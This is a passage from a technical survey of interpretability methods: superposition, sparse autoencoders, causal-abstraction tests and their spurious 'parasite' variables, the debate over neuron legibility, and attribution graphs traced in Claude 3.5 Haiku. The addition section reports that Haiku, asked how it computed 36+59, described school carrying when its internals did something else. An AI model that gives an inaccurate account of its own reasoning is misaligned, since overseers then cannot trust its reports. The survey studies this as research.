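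However, polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists other ways they can arise. For example, a network may have no more features than neurons, and represent them along directions that are at right angles to one another but don't line up with the neurons. Separately, *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* points out that even the exact directions a network computes with might not match any concept that people have.

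### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent three features, which we can call Texas, France and Japan. The directions that overlap least are 120 degrees apart:

v₁ = (1, 0)

v₂ = (−1/2, √3/2)

v₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

If the features have strengths a₁, a₂ and a₃, the activation is h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃. A later component can read the strength of Texas by computing r₁ = v₁ · h. Since the cosine of 120 degrees is −1/2, this gives

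r₁ = a₁ − a₂/2 − a₃/2

and the readouts for France and Japan have the same form. Raising a₁ by 1 therefore raises the readout for Texas by 1 and moves each of the other two by −0.5.

If only Texas is active, with strength 1, the readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A nonlinear function that replaces negative numbers with zero then recovers the right answer. If Texas and France are both active with strength 1, their readouts are only 0.5 each. If all three are active with equal strength, the vectors cancel and h is (0, 0), the same as when none are active.

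Ablating a neuron in this example can weaken one feature and introduce another. When only France is active, h is about (−0.5, 0.87). Setting the second neuron to zero leaves (−0.5, 0), which gives readouts of −0.5 for Texas and 0.25 for both France and Japan. A better edit couldn't fully solve this problem. The three directions add up to zero, so the three readouts always do too, and no change to h can alter just one of them.

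Real models have thousands of dimensions, so their features can be much closer to perpendicular. Two directions 84 degrees apart interfere by only about 0.1. But many features may be active at once, and small interferences can add up.

Superposition also affects the connections between features. If one component writes the Texas feature and a later one reads the France feature, the connection between them has a strength of −0.5, even if no text involves both. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) call such connections interference weights when they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They point out that even a perfect list of features would not solve this problem, because features that never interact on real text could still have strong connections that look meaningful. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections went unused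 across millions of tokens because the features they link were never active together.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover the features from recorded activations, without any labels. Researchers first run the model on a large body of text and record the activation h at one site for each token. They then train the autoencoder to compute

f = max(0, W_e h + b_e)

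ĥ = W_d f + b_d

The first line, the encoder, turns h into a list f of feature activations that is usually much longer than h. The second line, the decoder, rebuilds h by adding up a fixed direction for each active feature. Training adjusts the matrices W_e and W_d and the constants b_e and b_d to minimise

|h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The squared term penalises poor reconstruction, the other term penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then label each feature by reading the texts on which it is most active. To test a feature, they change its value in f and let the model continue from the altered activation.

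In 2023, Anthropic researchers used this method to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. Human raters found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. A variant called a transcoder is trained to predict an MLP block's output from its input, instead of reconstructing a single activation.

The reconstruction is only approximate. In the example with three features, suppose the encoder's rows and the decoder's columns are v₁, v₂ and v₃ and the constants are zero. When only Texas is active, f is (1, 0, 0) and the reconstruction is exact. When Texas and France are both active, f is (0.5, 0.5, 0), and ĥ is half as long as h.

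Such errors can make a large model much worse at predicting text. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that when the output of one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time replaces the residual stream at a single layer, the model usually predicts text no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Neel Nanda replied that the point seemed right but that converting a loss into compute is difficult.

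Researchers can avoid the damage by keeping the part of h that the autoencoder missed and adding only the change in the features:

h′ = h + W_d(f′ − f)

where f′ is the edited list. The model then behaves normally when f′ = f. But the missing part stays in place during every experiment, so if it contains a cause of the output, or a backup for one, no edit to the features will reveal it.

Features also depend on the size of the dictionary. A small dictionary might have a single feature for Texas, which a larger one divides into separate features for its cities, politics and football teams, an effect called feature splitting. In the same model, ablating the single Texas feature might change the answer about Dallas, while ablating any one of the narrower features might not. A claim that "the Texas feature" caused an output is therefore incomplete without the dictionary the feature came from.

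A feature can also activate reliably on a concept without influencing the model's behaviour. As with probes, later layers may not use it. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) reports another reason from earlier work: the direction that best detects a concept can differ from the direction that changes it. Suppose Texas has the direction (1, 0) and oil has the direction (0.8, 0.6). A readout along (0.6, −0.8) detects Texas and ignores oil, because it is perpendicular to the oil direction. But adding that vector to the activation raises Texas by 1.67 and lowers oil by 1.33. Someone who steered with the detector would get a model that avoids the subject of oil, and might wrongly attribute this to the Texas feature.

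Plausible labels are not strong evidence either. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found regions whose activity appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures, because they had not corrected for the huge number of regions tested. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare this to findings that sparse autoencoders, probes and even causal analyses yield convincing explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. An untrained copy of the model is therefore a useful control for a dictionary of features, as random labels are for a probe.

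### Testing a whole algorithm

With sparse autoencoders, researchers start from the activations and look for concepts. They can also start from a proposed algorithm and check whether the network contains its variables. To compute 27 + 64, for instance, a model might add the ones digits (7 + 4 = 11), carry the 1, add the tens digits (2 + 6 = 8), and add the carried 1 to the tens (8 + 1 = 9) to get 91.

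To test this, they pick a second sum without a carry, such as 18 + 11. In the algorithm, replacing the first sum's carry with the second's changes the answer from 91 to 81. In the network, they copy the part of the activation proposed to hold the carry from a run on 18 + 11 into a run on 27 + 64. If the proposal is right, the network should also answer 81. This test is called an interchange intervention, where the prompt that receives the value is the base and the prompt that supplies it is the source.

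The idea behind the test is causal abstraction. It requires a map τ that translates states of the network into states of the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if two conditions hold:

1. Every state of the algorithm corresponds to some state of the network.
2. Intervening on the network and then translating the result with τ gives the same state as translating first and then making the matching intervention on the algorithm.

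Researchers can't check every intervention, so they estimate agreement from a sample of n pairs of prompts. The interchange intervention accuracy is

IIA = (1/n) Σ 1[N(b ← s) = A(b ← s)]

where N(b ← s) is the network's answer to base b with the value from source s, A(b ← s) is the algorithm's answer after the matching change, and 1[…] is 1 if they agree and 0 otherwise.

A score of 80% may be less impressive than it sounds. If two sums both have a carry, swapping the carry between them should not change either answer. If half the pairs are like this and the network adds correctly, an intervention with no effect would score 50%.

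Muratore and Mathis point out another limit, that the score depends only on the answer an algorithm predicts after an intervention and not on the algorithm's steps. Two algorithms that predict the same answers therefore get the same score. They use this to simplify the method. The investigator lists the possible answers and states which one each exchange should produce, and the rest comes from the model's own probabilities. On science questions, the resulting alignment tracked the model's answers, including wrong ones, better than an alignment trained on the correct answers did, which makes it more useful for investigating why a model made a particular mistake.

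### Learning what to exchange

In the addition example, copying the whole activation would not isolate the missing carry, because in a late layer it would bring over the entire answer, 29. The carry probably isn't stored in a single neuron either. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a suitable set of directions in activation space.

Let A be a matrix whose r rows are perpendicular directions of length 1, with r much smaller than the number of neurons. The product π = AᵀA projects an activation onto those directions. DAS replaces the base activation h_b with

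h_new = πh_s + (I − π)h_b

where h_s is the source activation and I is the identity matrix. This takes the chosen directions from the source and everything else from the base. For example, let h_b = (3, 1), h_s = (1, 5) and the single direction be (0.6, 0.8). The base measures 2.6 along this direction and the source measures 4.6, so we add 2 × (0.6, 0.8) to the base and get (4.2, 2.6).

The program runs the rest of the network from h_new, compares the output with the algorithm's prediction, and adjusts A to reduce the difference. It repeats this over many pairs of prompts while the network's weights stay fixed. Researchers then measure accuracy on pairs the program has not used.

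DAS can find a variable that inspecting single neurons would not reveal. But it searches for any direction that produces the predicted answers, even one the network doesn't normally use. Testing on new pairs shows that the direction works on similar prompts, but not why it works.

### Patches through dormant pathways

Makelov and colleagues (2024) described how such a search can succeed for the wrong reason. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) recounts the dispute that followed. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is −1 for one type of prompt and 1 for another, but it has no effect on the rest of the network. Changing the second would change the output, but it is 0 on every prompt. Makelov and colleagues call the second direction dormant.

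Exchanging either coordinate alone has no effect on the output. With base (−1, 0) and source (1, 0), the activations differ by √2 along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2, so exchanging that direction adds (1, 1) to the base and produces (0, 1). This moves the dormant coordinate from 0 to 1, and the output changes. It looks as if the network reads the type of prompt from the diagonal, although copying the source's whole activation would have changed nothing.

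Makelov and colleagues consider such a result an illusion because the patch depends on a direction that the rest of the network ignores. Wu and colleagues answered that this is no reason to reject it, since a real feature may include a part that the network ignores. If the two types of prompt have activations (−1, −1) and (1, 1), and later layers use only the second coordinate, the feature still lies along the diagonal. Swapping the component along that diagonal turns one natural activation into the other.

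Wu and colleagues seem right that an ignored part is harmless in itself. The two cases differ in whether the coordinate that affects the output varies between ordinary prompts of the two types. In Makelov's case it never does. A researcher can therefore split a learned direction into the part that later layers respond to and the part they ignore, and check whether the responsive part varies without intervention. This is straightforward when the next step is a matrix multiplication, but in a deep network the two parts may not separate cleanly. Something similar to the illusion occurred in a small network that Grant and colleagues built, where a patch worked through a unit that no natural input activated.

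### Unrestricted maps fit any algorithm

DAS assumes the network stores each variable along straight directions. There is growing evidence that some information is not stored this way, so it seems natural to let the program learn a curved map φ instead. The program would transform the activation with φ, exchange some of the new coordinates, and transform the result back with the inverse, φ⁻¹.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if φ can be any reversible map, then under fairly weak assumptions any network aligns perfectly with any algorithm for the same task, which makes the test uninformative. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations (injectivity), and that the later layers can produce every possible output from some activation (surjectivity). Their definition of alignment also requires the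 algorithm and the network to give the same answers when nobody intervenes.

The addition example shows roughly why this works. Because 27 + 64 and 18 + 11 produce different activations, a complicated enough map can act as a table with an entry for each sum. The entry for 27 + 64 could record a carried 1 even if the network never computes a carry. After the exchange, φ⁻¹ has to return an activation that makes the network answer 81. Surjectivity guarantees that such an activation exists, so the table can list it. The carry is then stored in the map, and the network only identifies the sum and produces an answer.

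Sutter and colleagues found alignments even for networks that could not do the task. Nonlinear maps reached over 80% interchange accuracy on small untrained networks in a task that tests whether pairs of objects are equal. On untrained language models, they reached 100% on the indirect-object task, where the model must choose "Mary" rather than "John". The maps also aligned the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't solve that task. Earlier work on the equality task used linear maps and found the first layer easier to align than other layers, but this difference disappeared with more powerful maps.

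Restricting φ to straight directions prevents this, but it assumes that networks store information along such directions. The test may then miss real variables that are stored differently, yet without the restriction anything can pass it. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they see no principled way to decide how complicated a map should be.

One of their results suggests a partial answer. As training went on, simpler maps were enough to reach a perfect score, as one would expect if the network learns to do part of the computation that the map had been doing. A researcher could therefore compare the simplest map that succeeds on a trained network with the simplest one that succeeds on an untrained copy. If the trained network needed a much simpler map, that would show that training made the variable easier to extract, though not that the network uses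 it.

### Linear maps can also find spurious variables

*Parasite Features*, released in November 2026, shows that straight directions are no guarantee either. In its thought experiment, a model correctly follows a singular subject with "is" and a plural one with "are". Someone proposes the absurd algorithm that the model uses "is" after a masculine subject and "are" after a feminine one, so it would continue "The woman next to the counter" with "are".

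Suppose the activation has a coordinate g for gender, −1 for masculine and 1 for feminine, and a coordinate n for number, −1 for singular and 1 for plural. The model chooses the verb from n alone. A linear map can define new coordinates

z₁ = g

z₂ = n − g

If the base is "the man", then g = −1 and n = −1, so z₁ = −1 and z₂ = 0. If the source is "the woman", its z₁ is 1. Exchanging z₁ and transforming back gives g = 1 and n = z₂ + z₁ = 1, so the model writes "are". If the source is another masculine subject, z₁ and the verb stay the same. As long as the base has a singular masculine subject, every exchange matches the absurd algorithm, although gender never affects the verb in normal use.

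The paper calls z₁ a parasite feature. It combines a direction that separates the prompts (gender) with an unrelated direction that steers the output (number). Unlike a dormant direction, the number coordinate is active in ordinary text, so checking that it varies in such text would not expose the problem.

*Parasite Features* proves that an invertible linear map can always do this if both directions exist and each group of prompts is tightly clustered. The clustering matters because the map turns differences in gender into differences in number. If two feminine subjects had g = 1 and g = 1.3, exchanging them would move n by 0.3, which must be too little to change the verb. The paper also proves a version, under stricter conditions, for the rotations that ordinary DAS uses.

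The experiments used rotations followed by a linear map on only two coordinates. In Pythia-1B, these maps made a subject's gender control whether the model favoured singular or plural verbs. In Llama-3.1-8B, they located the carry in two-digit addition, which earlier work with rotations alone had not. The second result would normally count as a discovery, since a carry is a sensible thing for a model to compute.

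To check what the maps captured, the team moved prompts to points all over the two-dimensional space and recorded how the outputs changed. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, each group of prompts already lay in the region that produced its verb. For gender and the carry, the prompts differed along one diagonal and the outputs changed along the other. The team then removed the two dimensions that supposedly held the carry. Llama's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1%. The team could also make the same information about the carry change the answer by amounts other than 10.

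The paper acknowledges that other components may have compensated for the ablation, so the ablation is not conclusive on its own. Together with the map of outputs, it is still good evidence that this alignment does not describe how Llama adds. Llama may still compute a carry somewhere else, or store it in a form that these maps can't detect.

These results suggest several checks on a high interchange score. Researchers can remove the discovered subspace and see whether the behaviour suffers, or look at where unaltered prompts fall relative to the regions that produce each output. They can also fit the same type of map to an absurd algorithm, as *Parasite Features* did with gender, and to an untrained network. If these controls score almost as well as the real proposal, a high score is weak evidence for the proposal. Méloux and colleagues argue for making such comparisons routine by treating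 an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives. The checks all use existing methods, but each can miss a spurious variable that the others would catch. *Parasite Features* speculates that sparse autoencoders may have the same fault if they merge a direction that detects one thing with a direction that steers another.

### The case for neurons

All these methods search for hidden directions on the assumption that neurons are hard to interpret. Nick Cammarata, who helped establish that assumption, withdrew it in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, he argues that he and others misread the original evidence for superposition and that most neurons are interpretable.

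The evidence came largely from InceptionV1. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons, apparently for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. He attributes the difficulty of interpreting the last layer to faults in the network's architecture, made worse by weak tools. When he retrained the network with modern improvements but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, he says the neuron that responded to cats and cars detects a V shape common to both.

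Cammarata bases his view of language models on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. About 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project he started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He attributes many apparent mixtures of jobs to gradual growth. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

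These percentages depend on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. An ingenious person can find something in common between almost any two inputs, and a V shape in cats and cars could be an example. A description is more convincing if it predicts something its author had not seen.

Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) tested this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by having AI agents write descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many MLP blocks. From a description alone, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, since few passages activate any given neuron strongly. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description. This undid 73% of the recoverable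 damage from ablating the neuron, so the descriptions capture much of what the neurons do in the model as well as what activates them. Tigges and colleagues still consider some neurons genuinely polysemantic.

Goodfire also ablated the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts on every pass, keeping 7.8%, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how this share changes with model size in 23 open models, using the same limit on the loss. The share of neurons that a model needs for each token falls as models grow, from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family, but the number needed rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has many more neurons. Goodfire's 7.8% figure also leaves out an expert that is always on, and when that expert is counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule.

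Other critics objected to the word "legible". According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), Neel Nanda thinks the claim stretches "readable" too far. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of leading models' inner workings. Hilton's estimate does not contradict Cammarata's audits, because someone could understand nearly every part of a model individually without understanding how the parts work together.

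Work by others supports part of Cammarata's case. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to the residual stream, not only what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to two unrelated topics, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds "John" in both cases. An automated description based on the neuron's inputs did not mention the name. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they found that neurons steered behaviour about as well as trained methods, but were usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples at detecting harmful text.

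Legible neurons and superposition can also exist in the same model. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects overlapping directions in the residual stream, which needs more compression, but not among MLP neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. If this is right, neurons may be good units for studying MLP blocks, but experiments on the residual stream would still need sparse autoencoders or DAS, with the weaknesses described above.

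Even then, a single neuron would rarely be the whole cause of an answer. Shone and Dunlap found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. Ablating them one at a time would make each look unimportant, as with the overdetermined causes discussed earlier. In the largest Gemma 3 model, explaining one token would require finding the few neurons, out of about 286,000, that account for it.

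## Tracing a single output through an attribution graph

Researchers build an attribution graph to find the internal steps that led to one token on one prompt. Most of its nodes are features, and its edges estimate how much each feature contributed to later ones and to the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in a companion paper. Researchers compute the graph in a simplified stand-in for the model, so its edges are hypotheses about the original model until someone tests them there.

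### Building the stand-in

The work starts with a transcoder, the variant of a sparse autoencoder that imitates an MLP block. In the cross-layer version that Ameisen and colleagues use, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones. For layer 3,

a₃ = JumpReLU(E₃x₃)

ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

where x₃ is the residual stream, a₃ the list of feature activations, ŷ₃ the predicted MLP output, and the Es and Ds are matrices that training adjusts. JumpReLU keeps numbers above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of them active on an average token, and its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%.

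Letting features write to many layers keeps the graphs short. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders limited to one layer each gave a path of seven consecutive Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced them to features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it omits a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. The original model may contain that loop.

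Next, the researchers replace every MLP block with the transcoder's prediction and leave the attention heads unchanged. This replacement model can run by itself, but its errors accumulate from layer to layer. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts, which excluded easy cases where the original gave the right token a probability of 80% or more.

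To match the original model more closely, researchers build a separate stand-in for each prompt. They run the original model, record each MLP block's output, and add a constant error term to the transcoder's prediction to make up the difference. If an MLP block outputs (2, 1) and the transcoder predicts (1.8, 1.1), the error term is (0.2, −0.1). They also freeze the attention patterns and the denominators used in the rescaling step (normalisation) at their recorded values.

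The replacement model now reproduces every activation and logit of the original on that prompt. The error terms guarantee this match however poor the transcoder is, so it is not evidence that the two models work the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but can diverge from it as soon as the input changes.

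### Edges and pruning

With attention and normalisation frozen, features affect the inputs of later features linearly. The edge from a source s to a target t is

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the source's activation. The effective weight w(s→t) adds up all the routes from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, leaving out routes through other features. The edges into a feature add up to its total input. Besides features, the sources include the prompt's tokens and the error terms, which have no incoming edges because nothing in the stand-in explains them.

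Suppose a feature that promotes "Austin" has four sources. A Texas feature has activation 4 and weight 0.5, a feature for naming capitals has activation 3 and weight 0.6, a Dallas feature has activation 2 and weight 0.25, and an error term contributes 0.7. Multiplying each feature's activation by its weight gives edges of 2, 1.8 and 0.5. With the error term, the total is 5, so the Texas feature supplies 40% of the input.

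Even a short prompt can give millions of edges. To prune them, a program takes their absolute values and rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. It then measures each node's influence on the output by multiplying the edges along every path and adding up the paths. If M is the matrix of rescaled edges, the influences are the entries of

M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

In the example, suppose the "Austin" logit gets 50% of its input from the feature that promotes "Austin" and 20% directly from the Texas feature. If the Texas feature also supplies 40% of the promoting feature's input, its total influence on the logit is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. By default, the program keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence, which usually reduces the number of nodes tenfold. Researchers label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

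### From Dallas to Austin

In Haiku's graph for "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Dallas features activate Texas features. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. Both routes lead to features that promote "Austin". Direct edges from Dallas to "Austin" form the shortcut that coexists with the two-step route.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by intervening in Haiku itself. When they inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. Inhibiting the features for the word "capital" left the Texas features largely unchanged, as expected from the graph.

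Some of these confirmations are weaker evidence than they seem. Ameisen and colleagues point out that with attention frozen, an intervention is almost certain to confirm a direct edge. If the Texas features read what the Dallas features write through fixed weights, then reducing the Dallas features reduces the Texas features by arithmetic. A real test must show that the effect continues along the path and changes the answer.

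Lindsey and colleagues also ran a more demanding test, in which they swapped the state. They built a second graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified its California features. When they inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Many kinds of damage could make "Austin" less likely, but few would produce the capital of the substituted state. The prompt still said "Dallas", so the shortcut was not enough to preserve the original answer at the intervention strength they used.

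However, the evidence is weaker because these edits are so strong. To inhibit a feature, the researchers usually set it to a negative multiple of its normal value, because setting it to zero often changed the output too little. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because their features capture only part of each mechanism. But a transcoder feature is never negative in normal operation, so the edits may put the model in a state it would not reach by itself. The researchers also typically tried each edit at several layers and used the one with the largest effect. These objections apply less to the swap to California than to plain inhibition, because the swap should produce a particular answer.

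### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku's graph for "calc: 36+59=" has two main routes. One estimates the sum, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a sum near 92. The other finds the sum's last digit, 5, from the last digits 6 and 9. Together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

The second route uses what Ameisen and colleagues call lookup-table features, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. There is a mathematical reason for this extra step. Suppose a feature's input is f(a) + g(b), where a and b are the numbers being added. Then

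[f(1) + g(4)] + [f(2) + g(3)] = [f(1) + g(3)] + [f(2) + g(4)]

If the feature is active when its input is positive, and is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it cannot represent "the sum is 5". The network first needs features for particular combinations, which later features can group by their sums.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. They also traced the answer in that conversation and found the same features as before, so the mismatch is not due to comparing two different prompts. Their explanation is that the model learned to add through one process and learned to describe addition through another, by imitating explanations in its training data.

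Interventions support the division into two routes. Inhibiting the feature for the final 6 suppressed the whole last-digit route and left the features for a sum near 92 mostly intact. The model then answered 98. That answer alone does not rule out carrying, since 39 + 59 is also 98. The size estimate barely changed, which is better evidence against carrying, because in the school method the tens digit depends on a carry from the last digits. But a carry could be hidden in an error term, so the finding that Haiku does not carry at all is less secure than the finding that it uses the two routes.

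The lookup-table feature for 6 and 9 is also active outside arithmetic problems, including in citations of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 36 appeared in 1995, and the model can predict that year by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. This intervention shows that the feature affects the predicted year, which its activity in the citations alone would not establish.

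### Planning a rhyme

Haiku continued the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break, where features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before Haiku wrote the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated them.

Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made the model write a different line, ending in "habit". The same kind of edit had no effect at any other token. Lindsey and colleagues also traced the word "like" and found that the planned "rabbit" had helped produce it. When they injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, Haiku may not have planned, or the transcoder may have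 had no feature for the word.

Anthropic later released open-source tools, developed by Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, for building these graphs on public models. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used them to study planning in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They count an internal representation as a plan only if it causes the model both to produce a particular later word and to write a context that leads up to that word. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model might already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", but this would count as planning only if the representation also helped to produce "is".

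The main test used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model that plans to write "accountant" should first write "an". The two smallest models always chose "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an" where it was needed, in more than 80% of cases. Its graphs contained features for "accountant" that promoted "an". Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely in sentences that needed it, and multiplying them by five made it more likely, even in the medium-sized models that usually failed.

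Hanna and Ameisen then tested whether an accountant feature promotes "an" only directly. When they boosted the planning features again but froze all the others to block the indirect routes, the effect was much weaker. This supports a longer path in the graph, whereas a test of a direct edge would have been nearly automatic. The poetry results differed from Haiku's. The larger Qwen models found a rhyme for more than half of 985 first lines and often identified it early, but seldom shaped the second line to lead up to it.

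### What a graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say the cases they published are selected successes, which show that a mechanism exists but not how common it is.

Missing features are one reason for failure. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the research model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". About 61% of the influence on the output started at the prompt's tokens and the other 39% at error terms. With single-layer transcoders, the error terms' share was 63%. In another case, Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled capitals, for malicious software. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

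Frozen attention patterns cause a different kind of failure. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku writes "Sally". The graph correctly traces this to the earlier "Sally" but does not explain why the model attended to it. In models that researchers understand better, certain heads attend to "Sally" because it follows an earlier "Aunt". When Haiku picks option B in a question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces "B" to the letter in the prompt but does not explain how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer. The interventions usually keep attention frozen too, so they cannot reveal this omission.

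A graph also contains only active features, although a model may produce an output because a feature was inactive. Haiku's features for being unable to answer are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why Haiku invented an answer, a researcher needs to know why these features were inactive. Lindsey and colleagues found the features by comparing a question about Michael Jordan with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. Without such a comparison, a researcher would have to guess which of millions of inactive features mattered.

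### Graphs built on neurons

Neurons could serve as the graph's nodes, without a transcoder, if they are as interpretable as some researchers now argue. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds such graphs for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It scores each neuron by its activation multiplied by the gradient of the leading logits, and keeps those above a threshold. Because these neurons are part of the model itself, there is no reconstruction error. The graph still relies on a linear approximation and does not explain what produced the attention pattern.

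Arora and colleagues also automated the grouping and labelling. Their program groups neurons that depend on the same prompt tokens and have similar effects on the output, and a language model describes each group. On questions like the one about Dallas, this recovered the route from city to state to capital that people had found by hand. A second model then used the descriptions to predict what the groups did. Automated descriptions predicted effects on the output better than human ones, with an average correlation of 0.81 against 0.65, and predicted dependence on the prompt about equally well.

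This makes it practical to examine many more outputs, and the two-step method is more credible because it gave a similar result in another model with other units. But even a good description of a group's estimated effects is only as reliable as the estimates. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons harder to interpret than transcoder features in their 18-layer model, so the best choice of node may depend on the model.

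### Predicted and measured effects

To test how reliable whole graphs are, rather than a few chosen paths, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the graphs' predictions. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.72. They also made the same changes in the stand-in and the original model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers, so long paths need testing more than short ones.

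Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, ran a similar check on FLUX.1[schnell], a transformer that generates images. They took the 30 most influential features in a graph, ablated each one in the original model, and measured the change in the other 29, which gave 870 pairs per graph. Across 30 graphs, the average correlation between the measured changes and the graphs' predictions was 0.66 with 500 backward passes per graph and 0.69 with 1,500. Like the earlier 0.72, these correlations compare only the sizes of effects, so a graph would not score lower for predicting that a feature strengthens another when it actually weakens it.

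Mazur and colleagues also compared the graph with a simpler way of choosing features. The model tends to draw a stop sign red even when the prompt asks for a white one. On eight such prompts, suppressing a red feature together with three features chosen from its graph produced the requested colour in 82.1% of images. Suppressing it with the three features most often active at the same time worked in 76.7%, and the difference was not statistically significant. The first method destroyed the object in 13.8% of images, compared with 21.7% for the second. Choosing features from the graph therefore worked somewhat better than choosing them by co-occurrence, though the improvement was smaller than one might expect from a causal map.

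A feature that contributes heavily to an output may also not be enough to preserve it when the prompt changes. In *WASD*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fixed the three to ten highest-scoring features from graphs of Gemma-2-2B and then altered the prompts. The output stayed the same in only 31–50% of cases, compared with about 92% for sets found by searching for features sufficient to preserve it. But their search set features to 6.5 times their highest recorded activation. At that strength, a feature may force a word that it normally has little to do with. The result is stronger evidence against using a graph's top features to control a model than against the graph as an account of one unaltered run.

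An attribution graph alone establishes how the numbers in the stand-in model add up to one output and how much of the total is unexplained. This is enough to suggest which features to test. Intervening in the original model can then establish that particular features affect the answer on that prompt, at the strength used and usually with attention held fixed. In the Dallas example, the swap to California is strong evidence that Haiku's answer depends on a representation of the state. It does not confirm the graph's other edges or show that Haiku uses the same steps when the question is worded differently.

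## Tests of whether the methods find the right cause, and only one

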